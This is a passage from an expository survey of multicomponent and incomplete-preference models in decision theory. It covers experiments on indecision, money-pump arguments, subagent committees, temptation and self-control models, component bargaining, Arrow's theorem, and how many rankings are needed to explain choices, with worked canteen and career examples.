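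where E stands for the expected value. If some functions favour x and others favour y, she has no ranking. In multicomponent terms, each function is a component, and the combination rule is unanimity.

Suppose the graduate has two functions, one that puts more weight on income and one that puts more weight on interesting work.

| Career | Income function | Interest function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 |
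| Law with €1,000 more | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Teaching | 5 | 7 |
| Accounting | 6 | 5 |

Both functions rank law with the raise above law without it, so she prefers law with the raise. But they rank law and teaching in opposite orders, with or without the raise. If every €1,000 adds 0.2 to the income function and 0.1 to the interest function, she will prefer law to teaching only after a raise of more than €30,000, when the interest function also ranks law higher. She will prefer teaching only if the lawyer's salary falls by more than €15,000, and between those two points she cannot rank the two jobs.

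The graduate cannot rank accounting against either law or teaching. But a coin toss between law and teaching has an expected utility of 6.5 on the income function and 5.5 on the interest function, both higher than accounting's. By unanimity, she therefore prefers the coin toss to accounting, even though she prefers neither law nor teaching to accounting. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one of its outcomes to at least one of the other's. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with independence, the condition on gambles that Allais's pattern violates, whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options.

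### Letting people say they do not know

To find out how common gaps are, Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 Americans to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was and $14 if it was not. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles, once when they had to choose and once when they could also say that they ranked the two gambles exactly the same or did not know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used each person's answers to predict which of two other gambles that person would prefer, and based some payments on the prediction. They left out of the prediction any comparison the person said they did not know how to make.

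About 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but only about 3% of all comparisons received that answer. Participants distinguished it from indifference. When comparing a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two as equal and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". They also tended to report indifference between similar gambles and to answer "don't know" when the gambles were further apart.

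Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of the result to imprecise tastes. Participants' uncertainty about how likely a verb was explains little of it, since 36% of those who were sure of the probability used the answer, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% still used it.

"Don't know" can also mean that someone lacks information or has not done the sums. In another version, the researchers hid some of the payments and wrote others as formulas containing unknown amounts. About half of the participants answered "don't know" for the most complicated pairs, and 76% gave that answer at least once. These people may still have had definite preferences about money.

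Participants also contradicted their stated preferences, choosing the other gamble in the forced version 14% of the time. Pairs that more people could not rank also produced more reversals, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 for the two reference gambles. If every reversal means that the person could not really rank the pair, 98% of the participants had incomplete preferences. But a person with one utility function and random errors would also reverse her choices, mostly between gambles she found almost equally good, and she might well say she did not know how to rank those. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot rule this out, so the figure of 39% is much better supported.

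Gaps in people's preferences may also explain some of the circular choices in other experiments. Transitivity failed in 4.0% of the forced choices, but in only 1.7% of the strict preferences people stated when they could also call two options equal or say they could not rank them. Of the intransitive forced choices, 29% involved a pair that the person had elsewhere ranked the same or been unable to rank, compared with 22% of the transitive ones, so the link is fairly weak.

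### Varying the answer on purpose

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva looked for gaps in people's rankings by asking them the same question several times. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 70% of the participants in this 2017 experiment varied their answers. Someone who cannot rank the options might vary her answers because she has no reason to stick to one, but so might someone who is indifferent between them.

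A later experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva helps to separate indifference from an inability to rank. They gave people a list of choices in which one option improved slightly from row to row, and let them leave any choice to chance. An indifferent person should be willing to do so in one row at most, since the next improvement would break the tie. But between 50 and 75% of people randomised in a way that suggested they could not rank the options in a range of rows.

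This still does not prove that the ranking has a gap, because some people enjoy gambling and others may prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone. Such a person can have a complete ranking with the coin toss at the top. The graduate's two functions give her no such reason to toss a coin between law and teaching. The income function ranks law above the toss, and the interest function ranks teaching above it.

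Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), studied choices involving an ambiguous prospect, one whose probabilities people do not know. Suppose a bet wins if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and a person thinks anywhere from 30% to 70% of the balls might be red. In a theory by Truman Bewley, she prefers one bet to another only if it is at least as good at every probability she considers possible. She therefore could not rank this bet against a known 50% chance of the same prize, and raising that chance to 55% would not help.

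About half of Cettolin and Riedl's participants made choices that did not fit complete preferences satisfying certainty independence, a weaker form of independence that covers only mixtures with a certain outcome. A second experiment tested whether these people had incomplete preferences or complete ones that violated certainty independence. About half of the participants fitted a version of Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences, and *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports that neither mistakes nor distorted probabilities could explain the pattern. Nielsen and Rigotti take the experiments to show that some people randomise because they cannot rank the options and others because they like randomising.

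*Difficult Decisions* reports a similar link. In its experiment, people who made choices that very general models of complete preferences could not explain also tended to randomise deliberately. But gaps in preference that come from unknown probabilities are weak evidence for a multicomponent model, since Bewley's theory explains them with a single utility function and imprecise beliefs.

Some of the wavering may also occur because people like the options equally. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose more than one item from each. Most came close to maximising a single utility function, but were indifferent between at least one pair of goods, and typically more than three.

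### Trading into a sure loss

A standard argument against gaps is that they can cost a person money. Thornley credits Ruth Chang with one version, from 1997. Suppose the graduate has an offer from a law firm and can swap it for a teaching job. She has no preference between them, so she may agree. She can then swap the teaching job for the same law job at €1,000 less. She cannot rank these two either, so she may agree again. If she does, she ends up with a worse version of the offer she started with.

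The owner of the flats in Tversky's example preferred every trade she made. The graduate's preferences only permit her trades, and she could have refused either one. Thornley therefore suggests that the graduate follow a policy of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up law at full salary, she refuses it at a lower salary and keeps the teaching job.

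Thornley proves that this policy never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and her own responses to them. Suppose the policy ruled out one of two remaining options, and she liked the other even less. By transitivity, both would be worse than something she had turned down. She would have foreseen this and taken that earlier option instead.

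In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses sure-loss arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. Thornley replies that the argument for completeness fails if people follow a policy of refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down, and that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. If Thornley is right, the threat of a sure loss is no reason to expect a sensible person to be able to rank every option. But the policy requires her to remember what she has turned down and makes her choices depend on her history.

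### A committee with vetoes

Thornley's work was part of a longer exchange about whether an agent with gaps in its preferences can do well. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, considers someone who will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for a pepperoni. She behaves like a committee of two in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles, and suggests that people behave roughly this way. A graduate who followed this rule would never lose her salary through swaps, because she would refuse the move from law to teaching, which scores lower on the income function.

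But vetoes can also block improvements. Suppose the graduate, now working, could take on evening legal work and unpaid Saturday tutoring.

| Plan | Change in income function | Change in interest function |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Legal work only | +3 | −1 |
| Tutoring only | −1 | +3 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

If the offers come one at a time, she rejects the legal work because it lowers her interest function and the tutoring because it lowers her income function. She ends up with neither, although doing both would raise both functions. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued in "Why Not Subagents?" that gaps in an agent's preferences lead to inferior strategies like this. The committee's members would do better to agree in advance to accept both offers. If they made enough such agreements, they would act as if they were maximising one weighted sum of their utilities, which is a single-objective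 model.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied that an agent can avoid both sure losses and missed gains without ranking every pair of options, if it compares whole plans and rejects any that is worse than another available plan. In this example, the rule excludes only "neither". The graduate may pick any of the other three plans, which remain unranked.

In the discussion that followed, Wentworth objected that once the person in the example has picked a plan, she will behave as if her preferences were complete. The example supports this, since she would do both kinds of work if she weighted the two functions equally, and only the legal work if the income function had more than three quarters of the weight. Petersen answered that she might pick a different plan next time. If a mule that cannot rank hay and water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where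 it will end up, but we have not learned that it prefers hay.

Petersen concedes that unexpected options can close some gaps. If the graduate turned down law with a raise to teach, and is later unexpectedly offered the law job without the raise, she must keep teaching. Petersen proves that such cases cannot close all the gaps. Petersen and Wentworth disagreed partly because they wanted an AI system with no preference about whether anyone presses its shutdown button, and Wentworth cared about what such a system would do. An observer trying to learn a person's preferences has a similar difficulty, because the graduate's firm refusal of the law job would look like a preference for teaching.

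### Learning two functions from choices

Benavoli and colleagues show how forced choices hide a person's inability to rank options. They assume that a person with two utility functions, when forced to choose, takes a weighted average of them, with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. Suppose the graduate's weight on the income function averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She always chooses law with the raise over law without it, because both functions rank it higher. But she chooses law with the raise over teaching only when the weight is above about 0.475, which happens roughly 60% of the time.

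At the average weight, law with the raise scores 0.15 units higher than each of these alternatives. The Boltzmann formula would therefore give it the same probability of being chosen in each comparison. An observer who assumed one function with constant noise would think the graduate was careless when choosing between law and teaching but strangely careful about €1,000.

As an alternative, Benavoli and colleagues let the person keep more than one option. In a simulation, each option was a number between 1 and 9, and two hidden functions gave it two utilities. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, the simulated person kept only 6.8, which was better on both functions. Offered 5.2 and 6.8, the simulated person kept both, because 6.8 was slightly better on one function (9.5 to 9.1) and much worse on the other (3.1 to 8.9). The learning program started with a wide range of possible pairs of functions and used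 the choices to estimate which pairs were most probable. From 100 choices among 60 options, it recovered the two functions except for their scales, which cannot be inferred from choices of this kind.

The program was given the number of functions (two) and the rule the person used, but nobody knows either of these for a real person. It also assumed that no two options tie. If one of Gerasimou's participants kept two items because she found them equally good, the program would attribute her choice to two functions that ranked the items differently. Offering her the pair again with one item slightly improved would help distinguish indifference from conflicting rankings, since an indifferent person would then keep only the improved item.

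## Ways of combining components into one choice

The learning program in that simulation already had the rule the person used to combine her two utility functions. Economists have proposed several rules that real people might follow. To compare them using a single lunch, suppose an office worker's canteen sells three dishes. One of her components scores them for health and the other for taste.

| Dish | Health | Taste | Sum |
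|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Pasta | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Cake | 1 | 9 | 10 |

If she always adds the two scores, she picks pasta. The sum is her utility function, so this is a single-objective model. Other fixed weights also give a single ranking. She picks pasta if health has between 37.5% and about 57% of the weight, salad if health has more, and cake if it has less.

### Switching

Under a switching rule, a single component determines each choice. The office worker chooses salad when the health component determines her choice and cake when the taste component does. She never chooses pasta when all three dishes are available, because neither component ranks it first.

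Selecting the component at random, with fixed probabilities, cannot explain decoy effects, but letting cues select it allows more patterns of choice. Suppose a diner's health component decides unless she can see cake, in which case her taste component decides. She takes salad when the menu is salad and pasta, and cake whenever it is on the menu. A single ranking (cake, salad, pasta) fits all these choices. Her choices reveal the switch between components only when she can see a cake she can't buy, perhaps because it is reserved for a party. She then takes pasta over salad.

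A cue can also turn an unappealing option into a decoy. Suppose the canteen sells only salad and pasta, and the taste component makes the choice on 20% of days. The canteen then adds a stale doughnut that scores 0 for health and 5 for taste, and neither component ranks it first. If seeing the doughnut raises the taste component's share of days to 50%, pasta's share also rises from 20% to 50%, which violates regularity.

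The evidence for switching is mixed. A random mixture of rankings fitted nearly all the choices in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment. Hunger may have acted as a cue when people in Amsterdam planned their snacks, although projection bias explains that result too. The compromise effect is harder to explain by switching, because a customer who switches between caring only about price and only about quality would never buy the middle one of three beers.

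### Elimination in sequence

*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) studies a rule in which one component draws up a shortlist and another chooses from it, always in the same order. Suppose the office worker first rules out any dish that scores more than six points lower for health than another dish on the menu, then takes the tastiest of the rest. She rules out cake when salad is on the menu, because cake scores eight points lower, but not when pasta is the only other dish, because cake scores only five points lower than pasta.

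She therefore takes pasta over salad, cake over pasta, and salad over cake, a cycle that no fixed utility function could produce. When all three are on sale, she rules out cake and takes pasta. Adding salad to a menu of pasta and cake thus makes her switch from cake to pasta, which no fixed utility function could produce either.

The six-point threshold is Tversky's idea. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2009) defend such thresholds with the example of a house buyer who cares most about price. Very few buyers would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars, so it makes sense to ignore small differences even on the most important criterion.

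Thresholds may also explain some choices by birds. In a 2001 experiment that Manzini and Mariotti cite, grey jays could fetch raisins from tubes. All the birds preferred one raisin 28 cm away to two raisins 42 cm away, and they all preferred the two raisins to three raisins 56 cm away. But none preferred the single raisin to the three. A bird would choose this way if it compared the number of raisins first and went for the nearer food when the numbers differed by only one.

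The same rule can make people abandon plans even if they have no present bias. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 per day can have €100 today or €105 tomorrow. She chooses the payment with the higher discounted value, unless the two values differ by less than €4, in which case she chooses the larger payment. Today the values are €100 and €94.50, so she takes the €100. If both payments are ten days further away, the values are €34.87 and €32.95. These differ by less than €4, so she plans to wait for the €105, but on the tenth day she will switch to the €100.

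But elimination cannot produce every kind of inconsistency. If she chooses salad over each other dish when offered only the two, she must also choose it from the full menu. Another dish might do better than salad on some later criterion, but salad would already have eliminated that dish on an earlier one. Manzini and Mariotti prove the result for any number of criteria. They also prove that elimination departs from a single ranking only when some pairwise choices form a cycle.

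This makes elimination a poor explanation of most decoy effects. Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, point out that an unappealing product can change a shopper's choice under this rule, giving the example of a soft-drink company that brings back its old cola as a decoy. In the beer example, though, the customer buys the $2.60 beer until the decoy is added, then switches to the better of the two $1.80 beers. Elimination can explain this only if she would choose the decoy over the $2.60 beer when those were the only two options. That would be strange, since she prefers the $2.60 beer even to the better $1.80 one.

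Manzini and Mariotti support their rule with earlier experiments in which circular choices were common. In one, 14 to 29% of choices among three options were cyclical, and in another, 52% of choices among four options contained a cycle. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time with three options and 62.5% of the time with four. Repeated choices, like those that Birnbaum and others collected, are much better evidence.

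In *Torn between want and should*, Borah and Garg (2020) propose a different elimination rule. A person first drops the option she thinks she should least choose, then takes whichever of the others she wants most. Their example is a dieter who orders no cola when the only size is small, but orders the small one when a large one is also available. The office worker would drop pasta from a menu of salad and pasta, and have salad. If cake were added, she would drop the cake instead and have pasta. She would choose salad over pasta or cake in a pairwise choice, but not when all three are available, a pattern that Manzini and Mariotti's rule forbids. Borah and Garg's rule therefore explains the compromise effect.

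Borah and Garg apply a more flexible version of their theory to an experiment by John List, in which people could share $5 with a stranger. When they could only give, 71% gave something, and the median gift was $1. When they could also take $1 from the stranger, only 35% gave anything, and the median gift fell to nothing. Giving nothing may seem less selfish when taking is possible, but to account for the fall in the median gift, Borah and Garg have to assume that people drop the two meanest options when they can only give and just one when they can also take. The theory can't predict such results in advance without a rule for how many options people drop.

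### Temptation and costly self-control

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, look at how people choose menus as well as what they take from them. In their example, someone prefers a vegetarian meal in the morning but expects to crave a hamburger at lunchtime. She may pick a vegetarian restaurant even if she could resist the hamburger, because resisting is unpleasant. They give a menu A the value

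U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where each maximum is over all the options in A. Here u measures how much she likes an option when nothing tempts her, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime she takes the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she takes.

If health is u and taste is v, the office worker values the possible menus as follows.

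| Menu | Dish she takes | Calculation | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 11 − 2 | 9 |
| Pasta | Pasta | 12 − 6 | 6 |
| Cake | Cake | 10 − 9 | 1 |
| Salad, pasta | Pasta | 12 − 6 | 6 |
| Salad, cake | Salad | 11 − 9 | 2 |
| Pasta, cake | Pasta | 12 − 9 | 3 |
| All three | Pasta | 12 − 9 | 3 |

Adding pasta to a menu of salad leaves her three units worse off because she gives in and eats it. Adding cake as well leaves her another three units worse off because, although she still eats the pasta, she now has to resist the cake.

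Her choices from these menus fit the same single ranking as the fixed sum. An observer who saw only her lunches would find no sign of conflict, but the conflict would show when she chose where to eat. She would prefer a canteen that sold only salad, and would prefer one that sold only pasta to one that also sold cake. She would also order salad if she had to commit in the morning, but buy pasta if she waited until lunchtime. The model therefore predicts that people will break plans and be willing to pay for fewer options. It can't explain decoys or circular choices.

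A purely present-biased person would also pay to remove cake from the menu, but only if she expected to eat it. Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts that people will pay to avoid even temptations they expect to resist.

A person's ranking of menus fits the formula exactly when it meets four conditions. Three adapt the usual conditions of expected utility theory to menus. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. For the office worker, the menu with both salad and cake is worth 2, which is between the 1 for cake alone and the 9 for salad alone.

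Set betweenness holds in this model because only the most tempting option matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up or vary by chance. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the condition is too restrictive. For example, someone who does not know whether she will crave cake or crisps might like a menu of salad, cake and crisps less than a menu of salad and either snack alone.

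The formula also assumes that each extra unit of temptation adds the same penalty for resisting it. In *Uphill self-control*, Noor and Takeoka (2010) let the penalty rise more steeply as the temptation grows, so choices from different menus may no longer fit one ranking. Suppose the penalty is the square of the gap in taste, divided by six. When the menu is salad and pasta, choosing salad means giving up four points of taste, so salad is worth 9 − 16/6, or about 6.3. Pasta is worth 6, so she chooses salad. When cake is also available, choosing salad means giving up seven points, so salad is worth 9 − 49/6, or about 0.8. Pasta is worth 6 − 9/6 = 4.5 and cake is worth 1, so she chooses pasta.

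This is the compromise effect again. With the same numbers, she would choose pasta over cake and cake over salad, so her pairwise choices also form a cycle. Rising self-control costs can therefore produce both broken plans and inconsistent choices at lunch.

### Planner and doer

In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described self-control as a conflict between a planner, who cares about a person's whole life, and a series of doers, who each care only about the present moment. The planner can change what a doer wants, but only at a cost. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model, from 2006, similarly has one long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Borah and Garg note that this model can be rewritten as a version of Gul and Pesendorfer's, with self-control costs that rise at either a constant or an increasing rate.

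Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, show that Gul and Pesendorfer's ranking of menus could also come from an open contest between a planner and a doer. The doer wants the most tempting option, while the planner wants the one with the highest u + v. Each spends effort to get its way, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If y is the most tempting option and x is the planner's favourite, the probability that the person gives in is

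[v(y) − v(x)] / [u(x) − u(y)]

When all three dishes are on sale, the doer wants cake and the planner wants pasta. The office worker gives in and eats cake with probability (9 − 6)/(6 − 1), or 60%. If she judges menus by the average healthiness of what she will eat, this one is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the same value for a different reason. In their account, she always eats pasta but finds it hard to resist the cake. In Bénabou and Pycia's, resisting does not lower her valuation of the menu, but she eats cake on three days out of five.

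The contest is therefore a switching rule whose probabilities depend on the menu. Cues are easy to add to the model. If a cake on the counter makes the doer's effort twice as effective, the odds of giving in rise from 3:2 to 3:1, so she eats cake 75% of the time.

Researchers cannot distinguish these two accounts using only a person's ranking of menus. They also need to know what she expects to choose and what she actually chooses.

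### Testing for self-control costs

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, collected all three kinds of evidence from 120 people at New York University. They had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second, usually for 45 minutes, and earned $2 each time they correctly reported it at one of five prompts. The temptation was an entertaining true story written by someone else in the room. Anyone who read it would be paid for only four prompts.

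Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, a computer gave them the free choice regardless of their ranking. This let Toussaert see what people did when they faced a temptation they had wanted to avoid.

About 36% of participants ranked no access to the story first, the free choice second and certain access last, as someone would who expects to resist at a cost. This self-control ranking fell to 23% when Toussaert counted only people who would give up money or time for the menus they ranked higher. Only 2.5% gave the ranking of someone who wants no access because she is sure she would give in. Nearly all of those with the self-control ranking predicted that they would resist, and only one of those who then faced the choice read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants.

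These results favour Gul and Pesendorfer's account over random giving-in, at least for this temptation. Participants also did worse at the task when they had a free choice, which may mean that resisting took effort. But at least 49 of the 120 violated the theory's assumption of set betweenness, including 41 who ranked the free choice above both other menus. These 41 may have wanted to keep their options open, which the theory doesn't allow, although many of them would not pay to do so.

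*Temptation to Consume Information* (Roy-Chowdhury, 2023) applied the same method to unwelcome news. Participants could take a $4 bonus that might reduce a donation to charity. A day later, some could find out whether it had. Almost half had ranked the menus as if the information tempted them but they would rather not see it. Few of them changed their minds when it was offered, and those who had been willing to pay more to avoid the offer took longer to turn it down.

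Roy-Chowdhury treats the extra time as a measure of the cost of self-control. That is plausible, but people may have taken longer just because they liked the two options almost equally.

Outside the laboratory, few people pay to restrict their options. Columbia University's lecture *Temptation and Self Control* notes that behavioural economists created most formal commitment schemes, which remain fairly small. Toussaert cites an experiment in which 59% of people wanted a commitment when it was free but almost nobody would pay even $0.25 for one. Self-control costs may therefore be common but small, or people may not realise how much a commitment would help them.

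### Bargaining between components

In *Reason-Based Choice* (2009), de Clippel and Eliaz treat a choice as a compromise reached by bargaining between two components. Their rule uses only the components' rankings. It starts a list for each component with that component's top-ranked option. If the two options differ, it adds the second-ranked option to each list, then the third, until an option is on both lists. Other researchers call this fallback bargaining.

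In the canteen, the health component accepts only salad in the first round, and the taste component accepts only cake. Both accept pasta in the second round, so the office worker chooses it. If the menu has only salad and pasta, the components disagree in the first round and accept both dishes in the second, which leaves a tie. Adding cake breaks the tie in favour of pasta, as in the compromise effect.

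Adding an inferior version of pasta can also break the tie. Suppose the canteen adds overcooked pasta, which scores 5 for both health and taste. The health component ranks salad first and good pasta second, while the taste component ranks good pasta first and overcooked pasta second. By the second round, good pasta is the only dish in the top two of both components. Bargaining therefore explains decoys much more naturally than elimination does, since the person doesn't have to prefer the decoy to the competitor overall.

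The rule has weaknesses as a description of people. It turns a tie into a certain win for the target, whereas real decoys sway only some people. It can't explain why the misshapen arrow made the target less popular. It also can't produce circular choices like those of Tversky's students, because it gives a clear winner between two options only when both components agree, and such agreements can't form a circle if each component's ranking is consistent.

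### Why rankings are not enough

A person with three or more components could let them vote, but majority voting can lead to circular preferences, as in the example of the marriage partners. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about all rules that combine two or more rankings of at least three options into a single transitive ranking, whatever the original rankings are. He added two conditions. If every component ranks x above y, the combined ranking must do so too. The combined ranking of x and y must also depend only on how the components rank those two options. The only rules that meet all these requirements make one component a dictator, whose strict preferences always win.

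With two components, suppose the health component ranks the dishes salad, pasta, cake, and the taste component ranks them pasta, cake, salad. If the rule follows health in putting salad above pasta, the combined ranking must be salad, pasta, cake, because both components rank pasta above cake. The rule therefore also follows health on salad and cake. Since the position of pasta must not affect the result for those two dishes, the rule must put salad above cake whenever health does and taste ranks them the other way. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that the rule must follow health whenever the components disagree. Declaring salad and pasta equal does not avoid the problem, because salad would still have to rank above cake.

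A person with no dictator among her components must therefore give up one of the other conditions. With majority voting she gives up transitivity, and with a points system her ranking of two dishes depends on a third. Suppose each component gives three points to its favourite dish, two to the next and one to the last, and salad, pasta and cake all get four points. If overcooked pasta is added to the menu and each component's scores start from four instead of three, good pasta gets six points while salad and cake get five each. If the office worker recalculates the points for every menu, she will be open to decoys such as the overcooked pasta.

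Adding up scores avoids Arrow's result because a score contains more information than a ranking. But it requires a common scale. If the taste component scored dishes out of 100 instead of 10, cake would get 91 points in total, pasta 66 and salad 29, and the office worker would choose cake, even though her rankings for health and taste would be the same.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model offers one way to find the common scale. They prove that when a person sometimes resists temptation, her choices between menus of gambles determine the size of differences in u relative to differences in v. In effect, the researcher learns how much health she would give up to avoid a given amount of temptation. Her choices at lunch cannot reveal this, because they depend only on the sum of u and v.

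### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a broader framework that allows several of these rules. They divide a decision into three stages. First, a person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her, such as health or taste. Then she commensurates the results, which means weighing them against each other to form an overall ranking. Finally, she uses that ranking to decide what to do.

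The second stage can depend on the context, and it may leave some pairs of options unranked. On an ordinary day, the office worker might add her two scores and have pasta. On her birthday, she might choose by taste alone and have cake. After a warning from her doctor, she might insist on a health score of at least 8 and have salad. She gives the dishes the same scores each time and changes only how she combines them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people don't always go through all three stages, since they often act out of habit.

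The framework allows so many ways of combining values that it can accommodate broken plans, decoy effects, circular choices and gaps in a ranking. Because it is so flexible, it is no more useful for prediction than a utility function with a separate entry for every menu until someone specifies how the second stage works. A version that predicted that she and other people would choose salad after any medical warning would be easy to test.

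## How many components choices can identify

A flexible combination rule makes it easier to fit a person's choices, and with enough components a model can fit any choices. Kalai and colleagues worked out how many are enough. In their model, a person has several rankings and can apply any of them to any menu. A ranking explains a choice if it puts the chosen option above everything else on the menu.

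### How many rankings explain anything

N rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices among N options, because each option can be at the top of one ranking. Whatever the person chooses, a theorist can say afterwards that they were using the ranking with that option at the top. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are also enough.

Suppose the office worker's canteen now sells salad, pasta, cake and soup, and she takes salad when all four are available. Any dish she does not take from the full menu, such as pasta, can be placed second in three rankings, with salad first in one, cake first in another and soup first in the third. If she takes salad, cake or soup from a menu, the ranking with that dish first explains her choice. If she takes pasta, at least one other dish must be missing, because she takes salad from the full menu. Pasta is then the best available dish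 in the ranking that has the missing dish first. The same method works for any number of options.

Two rankings can therefore explain any choices among three dishes. Of the 24 possible choice functions, six fit a single ranking and the other 18 fit two. If a theorist claims only that the office worker has two rankings, no choices she makes from a three-dish canteen could contradict the claim. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022) call the model non-testable for this reason in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*.

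With many options, nearly all choice functions need the full N − 1 rankings. If a person has only N − 2 rankings, at least two options are not at the top of any of them. Call these options a and b, where a is above b in no more than half of the rankings. Consider a menu that contains a, b and the top option of every ranking that puts a above b. The person can never choose a from this menu, because every ranking puts either b or its own top option above a. The number of such menus grows so fast with N that someone who chose at random would almost certainly take a from at least one of them. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, fewer than 0.2% of the possible choice functions for 20 options fit 18 or fewer rankings.

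A small number of rankings is informative when there are many options. If two rankings explain all of someone's choices among 20 options, her choices have a pattern that random choices would almost never have. But 20 options make more than a million menus, and researchers observe only a few of them, so a small number of rankings can much more easily explain the observed choices. Finding the smallest number of rankings that explains them can also be hard. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) proves that the problem is NP-complete for an arbitrary collection of menus, so nobody knows a fast method that always works.

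### When the count misleads

The guest at the tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Kalai and colleagues prove that this habit needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up, so ten rankings are enough for 1,000 slices. For slices of 100, 80, 60 and 40 grams, their method gives two:

- 80, 100, 40, 60
- 60, 40, 100, 80

One of these explains his choice from every possible plate, but neither describes anything he might want. The earlier explanation, that he wants cake but does not want to look greedy, is much better.

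The count can also be far too high. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a voter arranges N candidates from left to right and always picks the one in the middle, explaining the choices takes more than N − 6√N rankings and at most N − √N + 1. For 10,000 candidates, that is more than 9,400 and at most 9,901. They suggest that a better explanation is a person balancing two opposed rankings. De Clippel and Eliaz's bargaining rule needs only two components because it lets them compromise, whereas the higher count assumes that one component decides each choice. The rule moves down both components' rankings in step until it reaches a candidate they share. With five candidates, it goes through 1, 2 and 3 on the left-wing ranking and 5, 4 and 3 on the right-wing ranking, so it picks 3.

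Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting rankings is a crude method. They point out that the two-ranking explanation of the diner's choices is convincing partly because it is easy to say when he uses each ranking.

### Knowing the combination rule

*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that even a combination rule fully specified in advance typically has no testable implications unless the theorist also limits the number of components. The paper studies rules in which the way a person combines her utility functions depends on the menu, unlike in a fixed sum.

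Ambrus and Rozen measure how irregular a person's choices are by counting violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The number of violations that a rule can always explain rises in proportion to the number of components. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2008), shows that when rescaling the utilities doesn't affect the rule, explaining each violation typically takes at most five components. A theorist who can add five components for every failed prediction will therefore never have to give up the rule, so Ambrus and Rozen recommend collecting reliable information about the number of components.

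Some rules restrict choices whatever the number of components. In Alcantud and colleagues' model, a person can keep several options from a menu. Each component accepts some of the options, and she keeps every option that at least one component accepts. Choices made this way satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a violation would refute the model. But Alcantud and colleagues prove that a rule requiring more than half of the components to accept an option allows exactly the same choices, so choices alone cannot show which of the two rules she uses.

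### One set of choices, three favourites

Limiting a model to one or two components does not guarantee a unique answer either. The office worker who eliminated dishes in sequence chose pasta over salad, salad over cake, and cake over pasta, and chose pasta from all three. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) uses the same pattern to compare shortlisting with two models of limited attention, in which a person has one ranking but overlooks some options.

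| Model | Her ranking | Why she does not always follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Cake, pasta, salad | She rules out cake when salad is available |
| Limited attention | Pasta, salad, cake | She overlooks pasta when cake is the only other dish |
| Overwhelming choice | Salad, cake, pasta | She overlooks salad when pasta is available, and sees only pasta on the full menu |

Each dish is her favourite in one of these explanations. Other versions of each model also fit the same four choices. Akgün and Gerasimou count 12 for shortlisting, 11 for limited attention and 6 for overwhelming choice.

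Akgün and Gerasimou then applied the models to two experiments in which people chose among four or five options. Most people's choices fitted a single ranking. For the others, the limited-attention models fitted more people than shortlisting did, but they also fitted more sets of random choices. Often, thousands of versions of a model fitted one person's choices perfectly with four options, and hundreds of thousands did with five. Akgün and Gerasimou kept only the versions closest to ordinary maximisation, but several often remained. When they instead looked for a single ranking and allowed for a few mistakes, typically only one ranking fitted best, so an imperfect fit may reveal more about what someone wants than a perfect one.

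### Wants and bad planning

Even a theorist who knew the right number of components might not know which of them were wants. If the present-bias formula describes one set of wants, the person with the alarm clock makes a mistake by staying in bed, but if it describes two components, staying in bed satisfies part of what she wants.

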